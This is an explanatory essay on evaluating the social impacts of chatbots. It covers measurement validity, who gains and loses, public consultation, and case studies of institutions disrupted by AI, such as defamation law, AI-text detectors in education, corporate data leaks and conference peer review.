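**Capability evaluation** examines the system alone. An evaluator asks the chatbot when polls close in many places and counts the wrong answers, as in a hallucination test. Weidinger and colleagues argue that even this layer should cover credibility and social relevance as well as factual accuracy, since a video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone. A wrong closing time is believable, and it matters most just before an election.

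In a **human interaction evaluation**, an experimenter could ask participants when the polls close, let them consult the chatbot, and ask again. The experimenter could also record whether they check the official notice. Some people may become too distrustful and stop believing true information. Remedies need testing too, because research on fake news found that labelling some items as false can make unlabelled items seem more accurate.

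**Systemic impact evaluation** looks at the structures around the user. An evaluator might study turnout, trust in election officials, or the amount of false machine-written text in circulation. Weidinger and colleagues point out that such effects can be measured only once a system is widely used, although they can be forecast earlier. They cite as a model a 2023 study that compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

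A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why a good result at one layer can mislead:

people misled into acting = people who ask × error rate × share who act on the error

| | People who ask | Error rate | Share who act on the error | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1,000,000 | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |

A chatbot with a fifth of another's error rate can still mislead twice as many people if far more people ask it questions or a much larger share act on its answers. To estimate how many people a chatbot misleads, evaluators can multiply its error rate from a capability test, the number of people who ask it questions from adoption data, and the share who act on its answers from a user study. This estimate leaves out any wider loss of trust.

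These layers describe what the evaluator examines, whereas the individual, organisational and societal levels describe where an effect falls. A single-hospital trial of how the chatbot changes the provision of care can therefore count as systemic impact evaluation. Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or all at once. For example, they can forecast effects on jobs before anyone tests the model.

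Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the evaluations that existed on 10 October 2023. They counted a method only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system and published the result. Most evaluations were at the capability layer, and 75% examined text. Four examined audio, and none examined video. Information and safety harms, human autonomy harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harms had the least coverage.

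Representation had 83 evaluations, but their coverage was narrow. Of these, 60 dealt only with text and 17% dealt with links between occupations and two genders. Several discrimination benchmarks considered only binary gender or skin colour. BBQ was broader, with questions on age, disability and religion.

The survey lists the evaluations its contributors knew of at the time, and they did not claim to have found them all. Developers have since added tests in some areas where the survey found few, such as emotional reliance.

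### From a concern to a measurement

Once an evaluator has chosen an impact, the next task is to say what it is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced with concepts such as democracy or ideology. Nobody can observe these directly, and people disagree about what they mean. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

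1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the signs to look for and how they combine.
3. The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures, such as a questionnaire, a guide for annotators or a scoring rule.
4. The measurements are the results of applying those instruments.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding. Workers might disagree, for instance, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

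Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot is an example of how the levels apply to an effect on people. The definition, items and numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from a validated scale.

"Dependence" is a background concept that people use to mean heavy use, emotional attachment, loss of skills or excessive trust. Published lists also define overreliance differently. Weidinger and colleagues define it as emotional or material dependence and give declining skills as an example, while Solaiman and colleagues use the term mainly for trusting a system's outputs too much. Excessive trust and compulsive use can occur separately, since someone who doubts a chatbot's answers may still be unable to stop using it.

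**Systematised concept.** An evaluator might define an adult as unhealthily dependent on a chatbot if two conditions have both held over the past four weeks. First, chatbot use has repeatedly displaced something the person values, such as sleep or time with friends. Second, the person has repeatedly failed to cut down, felt distressed without the chatbot, or felt unable to make everyday decisions without it. This definition excludes a blind person who uses a chatbot all day to read labels, if that use displaces nothing they value.

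**Measurement instruments.** The evaluator now writes questions for users, or coding instructions for people who read conversations:

| Indicator | Questionnaire item | Coding item for a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | I lost sleep or cancelled plans because I was using the chatbot. | The user mentions missing sleep, work or a meeting because of the chatbot. |
| Loss of control | I tried to use the chatbot less and failed. | The user describes a failed attempt to cut down. |
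| Distress | I felt anxious or low when I could not use the chatbot. | The user describes distress over an outage or a usage limit. |
| Decisions | I put off an everyday decision until I could ask the chatbot. | The user says they cannot make a routine choice alone. |

Respondents answer from 0 (never) to 4 (almost every day), and a score of 2 (about once a week) or more means the indicator is present. The scoring rule, like the definition, requires displacement and at least one other indicator.

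**Measurements.** Two respondents might answer like this:

| | Displacement | Loss of control | Distress | Decisions | Total | Dependent under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

An evaluator who added up the scores and set the cut-off at 8 would classify both people the opposite way. The cut-off of 2 also needs to be justified, since a cut-off of 1 would include somebody who lost sleep once and felt low once. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* calls for justifiable thresholds that separate morally trivial differences from substantial harms in the particular setting. If 12 of 200 respondents meet the rule, the rate in the sample is 6%, which describes the chatbot's users in general only if the respondents are representative of them.

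Construct validity can fail in the definition or in the instrument. If the evaluator had defined dependence as more than three hours of use a day, even a perfectly accurate timer would measure the wrong thing. It would count the blind user as dependent and miss a person who spends ten minutes consulting the chatbot before every small decision.

Wallach and colleagues describe a failure of this kind from their own industry work on text that demeans social groups. Their list of demeaning patterns had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Members of the affected groups can spot such an omission if the evaluator shows them a plain-language definition. It would be much harder for them to spot in a classifier's code, which is a strong practical reason to write the definition down first.

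The other failure occurs when the definition is sound but the instrument cannot measure what it describes. A user who stays up until three every night may never mention it to the chatbot. Coders who read only the conversations would then find no displacement and report little dependence. The evaluator needs another source of information, such as a questionnaire or a sleep diary, rather than a new definition.

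It is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred, so Wallach and colleagues recommend checking validity in seven ways. Applied to the dependence questionnaire, the checks might be:

| Type of validity | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Face | Users and clinicians read the definition and items and judge whether they look reasonable. |
| Content | Specialists check that the items cover every part of the definition and nothing else. |
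| Convergent | The evaluator compares the scores with results from an established clinical interview. |
| Discriminant | The evaluator checks that the scores are not just a measure of loneliness or hours of use. |
| Hypothesis | The evaluator tests whether the scores confirm something already known about dependence. |
| Predictive | The evaluator tests whether the scores predict related behaviour, such as reinstalling a deleted app. |
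| Consequential | The evaluator considers what would happen if a company used the scores to restrict accounts. |

When Lum and colleagues compared standard bias tests with bedtime stories and customer profiles, they were in effect checking convergent validity.

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. Some developers say they already validate their tests against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that people may have produced the labels without a clear definition. Others object to the effort involved, and the response is that developers who already think about their assumptions will lose little by writing them down.

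That answer understates the work involved, since clinical interviews and follow-up studies take far longer than writing a definition. Their advice to demand stronger evidence when the stakes are higher is more persuasive. A team comparing two drafts of a system prompt can accept a rough measure of dependence, but a company that tells parents its product does not cause dependence needs a validated one. An existing scale for gambling or social media would not be enough by itself, because it may not be valid for chatbots.

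### Whose gains and losses, and over what period

Even with a sound definition, the evaluator still has to decide which people to include and when to measure them. Suppose an evaluator uses a ten-point wellbeing scale to study a companion chatbot, which is designed for friendship or emotional support. After a month, 900 of its 1,000 users have gained one point and the other 100 have lost five. The users also have 200 partners, who have each lost one point because of the time the user spends with the chatbot. By the sixth month, the 900 users have returned to their original scores, while the other 100 are still five points below theirs.

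| People and period included | Calculation | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Users after one month | (900 × 1 − 100 × 5) ÷ 1,000 | +0.40 |
| Users and partners after one month | (900 × 1 − 100 × 5 − 200 × 1) ÷ 1,200 | +0.17 |
| Users after six months | (900 × 0 − 100 × 5) ÷ 1,000 | −0.50 |

A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures. Most of the usual methods, such as ratings and A/B tests, would produce a figure like the first, because they observe direct users for a short time.

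An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed across users. A second chatbot that raised every user's wellbeing by 0.4 points would have the same one-month average as the first and would harm nobody. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to report the spread of results and, preferably, separate results for groups that might react differently, such as teenagers or people who live alone.

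Widening the scope makes an evaluation harder to run. Users' partners have no account with the company, so an evaluator has to recruit them separately. Long studies may finish after the developer has replaced the model. Weidinger and colleagues add that some harms are too small to detect in a single interaction and become visible only across a large population. They compare this with the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. An evaluator who cannot run the wider study can at least state which people and periods the result covers.

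### Whether to set benefits against harms

The first row of the table adds gains and losses together. Wang and colleagues reject this "net benefits" approach because weighing all the positive and negative outcomes of a technology used across a whole society is logistically difficult, and because readers can't see from the total who gains and who loses. In the example, they couldn't tell from +0.40 that a tenth of users became much worse off.

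Adding one person's loss to another's gain also assumes a common unit and a rule for combining them. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that decision theorists have studied extensively how to combine different people's utilities or harms. One rule might add up the gains and losses, while another might give extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. Choosing between them is an ethical decision that more data cannot settle.

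One reason to consider benefits is that a count of harms alone cannot settle whether to release or withdraw a chatbot, which is the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Withdrawing the companion chatbot after a month would spare 100 users harm but take a benefit away from 900. Counts of harm also tend to rise with the number of users, so a useful, popular product can look worse than a useless one with few users. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which explains how to build a structured ethical case for using a system, acknowledges that few activities are free of risk and that exposing people to some risk can be justified.

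The same paper sets conditions on such a justification. It quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A company could not excuse observed distress among users by predicting that its chatbot will one day end loneliness. The paper also calls for a table that matches each benefit to the people who receive it, to help judge whether the outcome is just. The table would show, for example, whether the benefits go to users while the risks fall on their partners.

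The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to study how benefits are distributed, so they object to the single total rather than to counting benefits. An evaluator can meet both concerns by reporting gains and losses separately for each group and leaving the weighing to a later, explicit decision. Uses that violate people's rights should be ruled out before that decision because, as Solaiman and colleagues hold, no evaluation can justify them.

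Evaluators are better prepared to measure harms than benefits. Several lists of harms exist, though none is generally accepted, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* found no consensus on a list of benefits. Until evaluators define benefits as carefully as harms, any total of the two will rest on unequal evidence.

### Who makes the choices

The published lists mostly reflect the views of specialists. Solaiman and colleagues brought together thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government for two workshops. The first produced the categories, and the second examined whether evaluating them was feasible. Thirty more researchers joined a later session. Weidinger and colleagues worked from earlier publications. They acknowledge that deciding which harm to measure, which metric to use and what score is acceptable involves value judgements, and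 argue that thresholds need a legitimate source, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes affected people.

For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 members of the public in the United States through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. Each participant read a description of chatbots' capabilities and limitations, then wrote a short fictional story of at least 1,000 characters about the future impact of a personal chatbot. The story could be hopeful, worrying or both. Participants then explained why the impacts mattered to them and how those impacts related to their values.

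The researchers removed 15 people who wrote about something else. They questioned 16 whose stories a detection program had flagged as probably written by AI, and 14 of these withdrew. That left 106 stories, which the researchers sorted by theme. About half concerned private everyday life, followed by business and creative work. Because a story could contain several impacts, the percentages below add up to more than 100:

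| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 stories (44.3%) | 40 stories (37.7%) |
| For society | 5 stories (4.7%) | 26 stories (24.5%) |

Participants wrote roughly as many desirable as undesirable stories about effects on individuals, but undesirable stories about effects on society outnumbered desirable ones by about five to one. People imagined chatbots that helped them gain confidence, learn faster or balance work and home. They also imagined unemployment, misinformation and power concentrated in a few technology companies. If this pattern holds in real use, users could rate a chatbot highly while expecting it to make society worse.

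Many of the fears were about relying on a chatbot that works well. Participants wrote about losing creativity, critical thinking and the ability to deal with other people. These concerns are close to overdependence, which was the main subject of few of the papers that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed. The comparison is loose because stories and research papers serve different purposes, but it suggests that an evaluator who consulted only the literature might pay too little attention to dependence.

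Some themes came from only one or two people, including a decline in religion and help for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Kieslich and colleagues regard these rare answers as valuable leads for research with the groups concerned. The public's main themes do not include energy use or the working conditions of people who label data, which are both on the experts' list. Writing stories about characters who use a chatbot may not lead people to think of either.

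*Particip-AI* (2024) surveyed people about future uses of AI in general, including the harms and benefits, the groups most likely to experience each, and the scale of the impact. When participants considered misuse and unintended consequences, they most often mentioned social and psychological effects (35.3%), followed by economic ones (32.5%). When they considered a system that performed badly, they most often mentioned economic harm (33.6%). The wording of the question therefore affects which harms people name, and an evaluator who asks only about malfunctions may hear less about loneliness or dependence.

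Neither study measures how common or serious any impact is. Kieslich and colleagues present their results as guidance on where to look first. Their participants all lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and had enough digital skill to join an online panel. The description of chatbots' limitations given to participants mentioned accuracy, privacy and bias, which may have prompted some of the stories. The stories were supposed to be creative as well as plausible, and the best tenth earned a bonus, which may have encouraged drama.

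The sample was also too small to compare groups with confidence. White participants described undesirable impacts more often than others did (59% against 44%), which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that AI can discriminate against people of colour. They treat this difference as a reason to conduct interviews, not as an established finding.

To reach people online panels miss, Kieslich and colleagues recommend face-to-face workshops, for example with the help of non-profit organisations. Weidinger and colleagues note that taking part takes time and labour and may expose communities to surveillance, so some may reasonably refuse.

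## Finding harms through disruptive events

Surveys and stories show what people expect chatbots to do. Evaluators can also start from harm that has already happened, by looking for established practices that have stopped working. Wang and colleagues call such a breakdown a disruptive event.

### What counts as a disruptive event

The term "disruptive events" comes from sociology. Aquino, Brand and Torche (2022), in *Unequal effects of disruptive events*, define them as life events that change people's living conditions and harm their wellbeing in several areas. Their review focuses on events that affect particular people or families, such as divorce, job loss, eviction, illness and imprisonment, but also considers recessions and natural disasters. The same event can affect some groups much more severely than others.

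Wang and colleagues keep the idea of unequal effects but apply it to institutions. They say a disruptive event occurs when the arrival of a new system means people can no longer deal with a problem in the established way. Suppose employers use cover letters to judge how well applicants write. If most applicants have a chatbot write the letter, that method stops working, even if the chatbot gave no applicant a bad reply.

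The adaptation leaves out part of the original theory. Aquino and colleagues give two explanations of why an event hurts some people more than others. One is that people with fewer resources, such as money, contacts or experience of dealing with institutions, find it harder to recover. The other is based on expectations, and holds that an event does more damage where it is rare and carries a stigma. These explanations can lead to opposite predictions about who is hurt most. Parental divorce, for example, tends to do more damage to the education of children from advantaged families, and some research has found that losing a job causes more depression among highly educated workers.

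Wang and colleagues rely mainly on the explanation from resources. An evaluator who did the same might overlook harm to people who are fairly well off. A false accusation of cheating may cause more distress to a student with a spotless record, while a student who doesn't know how to appeal may be more likely to be punished. An evaluator should therefore measure both distress and punishment.

### The method in six steps

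The following sequence is a reconstruction from Wang and colleagues' case discussions and recommendations, because they do not set out a procedure.

1. Pick an institution, such as defamation law or university assessment.
2. Record how it handled the problem before the chatbot arrived. Otherwise an old weakness may look like a new breakdown.
3. Identify what stopped working. This usually means finding an assumption that the chatbot has made false, such as the assumption that a well-written letter comes from somebody who writes well.
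4. Ask who pays for the repair and who lacks the means to cope. The people most likely to face the event are not always those it hurts most, so these need separate answers.
5. Ask what the developer could have done to prevent the breakdown or make it less costly.
6. Follow up later to see whether the institution has recovered and which groups have been left behind.

Wang and colleagues applied this approach to three cases from 2023. Later events now make it possible to carry out the follow-up.

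### Brian Hood and defamation law

Defamation law offers redress to people whose reputations are harmed by false statements. People who make serious accusations have usually risked a lawsuit or retaliation, but a chatbot can produce such an accusation with almost no effort and no obvious author.

ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. It gave convincing details, including three counts of conspiracy to bribe foreign officials, a guilty plea in 2012 and a sentence of two years and three months. On 21 March 2023, Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the formal first step towards a defamation case in Australia.

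A court would have had to decide whether OpenAI was the publisher of ChatGPT's words. Wang and colleagues thought the company might compare itself to a bookshop, which distributes works without being their author. Australia's High Court had already declined in 2022 to treat Google as the publisher of websites in its search results. Hood would also have had to prove serious harm by showing that enough people had seen the statement. This is harder with a chatbot than with a newspaper because each user receives a separate answer.

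Hood dropped the case, telling The Courier that it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than he could afford (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). Even working out whom to write to had been difficult. OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter at first and then pointed to a disclaimer on its website. The company later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about him. These changes reduced the damages he could expect from a trial. Wilding adds in *Test case tanks* that the publicity partly repaired Hood's reputation.

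Even Hood, a mayor and company director, could not afford to sue, but he could get journalists to report his side. An evaluator who asks who lacks the means to cope should therefore consider access to publicity as well as money. OpenAI's fix was incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a later report that questions about the scandal itself could still produce false information about Hood's role.

A similar claim reached judgment in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, summarises:

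- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters had no damages to recover.

The facts were so favourable to OpenAI that the ruling is a poor guide to other cases. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman warns that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits have no future. He also points out that the court judged OpenAI's care partly by industry standards, which a company of OpenAI's size largely sets for itself. Tedone expects harder cases to involve readers who relied on a false statement or spread it further.

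According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware, alleging that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. On 24 July 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law", but held that its early stages depend on ordinary precedents. She has not decided whether Google defamed him.

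### Essays and AI detection

Before ChatGPT, many universities used Turnitin, a program that compares a student's essay with earlier work and online sources. It could find copied passages, and warning students about it deterred some from copying. But a chatbot's essay is newly written and may not match any existing text. In two early studies that Wang and colleagues cite, a similar program caught only 20% of ChatGPT's essays in one and 40% in the other.

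Teachers responded in different ways. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania required his students to use ChatGPT, while others moved to oral exams or had students write in class. Many turned to detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Turnitin announced in January 2023 that it was developing one.

Wang and colleagues feared that these improvised responses would treat students unequally. Students who were good at prompting could benefit more, as could those able to pay $20 a month for the latest version. Imperfect detectors would also flag some innocent students, whose chances of clearing their names might depend on their confidence and connections.

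#### How many flagged students are innocent

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it correctly identified 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 200:

| | Written by AI | Written by students | Total |
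|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 72 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 148 | 728 | 876 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 124 flagged essays, 72 are honest, so 58% of the accusations would be false. A teacher might assume that a flag is 91% reliable because the detector clears 91% of honest essays. That confuses the share of honest essays that the detector flags with the share of flagged essays that are honest. The latter also depends on how many students cheat:

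innocent share of flags = (h × f) ÷ (h × f + a × t)

Here *a* is the share of essays written by AI, *h* is the remaining share, *f* is the rate of false flags and *t* is the rate at which the detector catches AI text. With OpenAI's figures, the innocent share of flagged essays is 87% if AI wrote 5% of all essays and 26% if it wrote half of them. A university rarely knows what share of its essays AI wrote, so it cannot tell how far to trust a flag even if the detector's published error rates are right.

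The rates may not apply to ordinary coursework, because OpenAI measured them on a deliberately difficult set of English texts. OpenAI warned users not to base decisions mainly on the classifier and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Detectors also falsely flag some groups of writers more often than others. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* mentions a finding that detectors had labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. OpenAI later said it had held back another detection tool partly because of the possible effect on non-native speakers.

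#### How detectors perform now

The best commercial detectors now mislabel far less human text as AI-generated. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one of them, Pangram, made almost no errors, while open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram and two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. All three caught nearly all the text that models had written from simple prompts, but did worse when a model imitated a particular author.

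Detectors may still miss a good deal of AI text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts. However, it missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts that a language model had rewritten, depending on the field. Applying the false-flag rate and the highest miss rate to the same 1,000 essays gives a very different result from 2023:

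| | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | Pangram, using its rates on abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays caught | 52 | 110 |
| AI-written essays missed | 148 | 90 |
| Honest essays flagged | 72 | 0.16 |
| Innocent share of flags | 58% | 0.15% |

The comparison is only illustrative, since student essays differ from scientific abstracts. But it suggests that a university with a good detector now has more reason to worry about AI use the detector misses than about wholly human essays it flags by mistake.

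Even a low error rate adds up when students submit a lot of work. If a detector falsely flags essays at rate *f* and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest student is flagged at least once over *n* essays is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For eight essays, this is 53% at the 2023 classifier's rate and 0.16% at Pangram's rate on abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same kind of increase in university applications, where each applicant submits several essays.

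The study of admissions essays also shows that a detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on how uncertain verdicts are counted. GPTZero and Pangram sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, meaning a text appears partly human and partly AI. Both had low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only "AI" verdicts. When they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less certain verdicts, its false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

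The harder problem now is how to treat students who write their own essays and use a chatbot to improve the language. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of texts with light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of the AI-written texts that the detectors had labelled as AI escaped both of them after a "humanizing" program rewrote the texts to disguise their origin.

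A student who openly uses a chatbot to correct their English may therefore be accused, while one who knows how to disguise a fully AI-written essay escapes. This supports Wang and colleagues' expectation that skill with the technology would help determine who gets caught. It also shows that better detectors cannot complete the repair on their own, because a university first has to decide how much help to allow.

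### Confidential data at Samsung and other firms

Companies protect confidential information by controlling where employees store it and whom they send it to. ChatGPT gave employees a strong reason to paste it into an outside website. After lifting an initial ban on the chatbot, Samsung found that three engineers in its semiconductor division had done so. One had entered source code from a semiconductor database, another had asked for help with code for finding faulty equipment, and the third had asked the chatbot to write minutes of an internal meeting.

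The danger was that OpenAI might use the material to train a later model, which could then repeat it to other people. Samsung banned employees from using ChatGPT. JP Morgan also restricted its use, and an Amazon lawyer warned staff not to share code after the company reportedly saw answers that reproduced internal data.

Such rules are hard to enforce. In a February 2023 survey by Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, 70% of workers who used ChatGPT at work said they were not telling their employers. Some employees used a VPN to get around bans. Wang and colleagues expected large firms to cope better than small ones, because a company like Samsung could build its own chatbot. Smaller companies might not be able to afford a private service for every employee.

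Wang and colleagues argued that OpenAI could have offered, early on, a paid version that did not keep users' data. In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train its models on customers' business data. This promise removed much of the original danger for companies that bought the product, but it did not protect firms that couldn't afford it or data that employees entered through personal accounts.

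To find out whether the predicted inequality appeared, an evaluator would have to compare how many employees at firms of different sizes have an approved chatbot and how many still put company data into an unapproved one. They would also need evidence of actual losses. In the Samsung case, information left the company's control, but Wang and colleagues do not report that a competitor obtained it.

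### Peer review at STOC 2027

The same steps apply to a more recent disruption. STOC is a leading conference on theoretical computer science, and a committee of researchers selects its papers from those submitted. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665.

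The committee adopted experimental rules in response. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

In the table below, the answers about unequal costs, developers and follow-up are suggestions for an evaluator to investigate:

| Step | Application to STOC |
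|---|---|
| Institution | Peer review in theoretical computer science |
| Earlier practice | Reviewers could usually assume that the authors of a sound paper on a hard problem understood it |
| What stopped working | A paper became weaker evidence of understanding, and the number of papers roughly doubled |
| Who pays and who lacks the means | Reviewers have more to read, and authors have to make videos. The video may be harder for people who speak little English |
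| What developers could have done | Consult conference committees before releasing models with much stronger mathematical skills, or give authors a record of what the model contributed |
| Follow-up | Compare acceptance rates by career stage and first language, and question some authors to see whether a good video reflects real understanding |

The effects may extend to hiring. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a group of theory faculty who asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. Someone who wrote ten papers before July 2026 could have all ten considered, but a student who began publishing afterwards could offer only three. The proposal may be a sensible defence against papers that authors do not understand, but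 the burden would fall mostly on newcomers.

Standard safety scores would not predict this disruption. Hood's problem began with a hallucination, but STOC's began because AI systems had become good at writing research papers. Making these systems more accurate would probably increase the number of submissions.

The two submission totals alone do not measure the effect of AI. The committee changed its rules in the same year, and the public list doesn't show how many papers AI helped write. A limit of five papers per author would tend to reduce the total, which makes AI a more plausible explanation for the increase. An evaluator would still want to know whether similar conferences with different rules grew as fast.

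### A false search summary in Munich

A German court case from 2026 fits Wang and colleagues' definition more closely than Hood's does. It concerned Google's AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes in response to a search. The overview answers questions much as a chatbot does, though it isn't strictly one. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the overview said the publisher was known for dishonest practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

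In the past, a company in this position could take action against the website that made the accusation. German courts expected a search engine to act only after being alerted to an obvious violation. Here, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies, so the publisher had no website to sue over that claim. The court noted that applying the old search-engine rule would leave a gap in people's protection (LG München I, 2026).

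The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had summarised the search results in its own words and added claims that did not appear in them. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that a chance to disprove a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability.

The publisher and a subsidiary that joined the case had to do much of the work of getting the summary fixed. Their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judgment came on 28 May, nearly four months after the complaint. A small business without a lawyer might have given up long before then.

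The court also observed that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims and to pay 80% of the court costs. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

The German case involved a different kind of claim from Walters v. OpenAI, which seems to have had the opposite result. Walters sought damages over a statement that its only known reader had not believed. The German companies sought an order to stop Google from repeating false statements, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. The two rulings therefore do not show that German law protects people better in every case.

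### Objections to the method

Wang and colleagues found their cases through news coverage, which favours well-known people and companies. Court records have a similar bias, because people can sue only if they know about a false statement and can pay for a lawyer. The method tries to find people without resources, but they are the least likely to appear in either source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover every effect. They add that they work at research institutions in the Global North, and that people harmed by AI might take a more critical view.

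Finding harms through disruptive events does not require a representative sample. One well-documented case can prove that a type of harm exists, and an evaluator can then estimate how common it is. But the method can miss harms that don't make the news. To find those, an evaluator could choose an institution before looking for news about it, then search less visible sources such as university appeals, complaints to employers or the records of free legal clinics.

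The cases also include little about benefits, because Wang and colleagues think developers already tend to anticipate positive effects and play down negative ones. But disruption can help disadvantaged people. In *Shaking Things Up*, Zhang (2021) argues that workplace upheaval can weaken old hierarchies and routines, giving women and racial minorities a chance to advance, and tests this theory with data on 37,343 mergers.

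An evaluator cannot assume the direction of an event's effect from the nature of the event, even when the event is clearly harmful. Aquino and colleagues cite a study of poor women in Mexican cities which found that exposure to local homicides during pregnancy was followed by better birth outcomes, apparently because the women used more prenatal care.

This fault is easy to correct by asking who benefits as well as who is harmed. Some people may be in both groups. For example, a student who writes in a second language may get better marks with a chatbot's help but also face a greater risk of being accused of cheating.

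The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. Students paid others to write their essays long before ChatGPT, so a scandal about AI-written essays does not show that cheating has increased. Recording the earlier practice gives a rough comparison over time, but other things may have changed in the meantime. Research on personal disruptions has the same problem. Aquino and colleagues note that people who divorce differ from those who do not, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of divorce. Testing whether an effect differs between groups also takes a much larger sample than estimating the average effect.

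The problem is more serious for some claims than for others. In the Munich case, judges could compare the overview with the linked pages and establish that Google's system had added the false connection, so they didn't need a comparison group. Showing that AI summaries have made defamation more common would require one, which designs for studying institutions can provide. Individual cases are still worth studying closely because, as Aquino and colleagues argue, qualitative research can explain why an event affects groups differently.

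Another objection is that these disruptions are just ordinary adaptation to new technology. The definition requires that the usual method no longer works, and Hood's case arguably fails that test. Australian law allowed him to sue. He told The Courier that a defamation case costs too much for the average person, but that was true before ChatGPT. The Georgia court also decided Walters's claim on fairly conventional grounds.

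Some problems with AI fall outside the definition. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* concerns an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. If the normal questioning of experts exposed the problem, the established method of checking their evidence still worked.

Wang and colleagues can accept that institutions adapt, because they are concerned with who is harmed in the process. Turnitin could develop a new product and Samsung could write a new policy, but a student wrongly accused in 2023 because of a poor detector gained nothing from the better detectors of 2026. An evaluator can treat a disruption as ordinary adaptation if the institution soon does its job again with similar resources and no group is left worse off.

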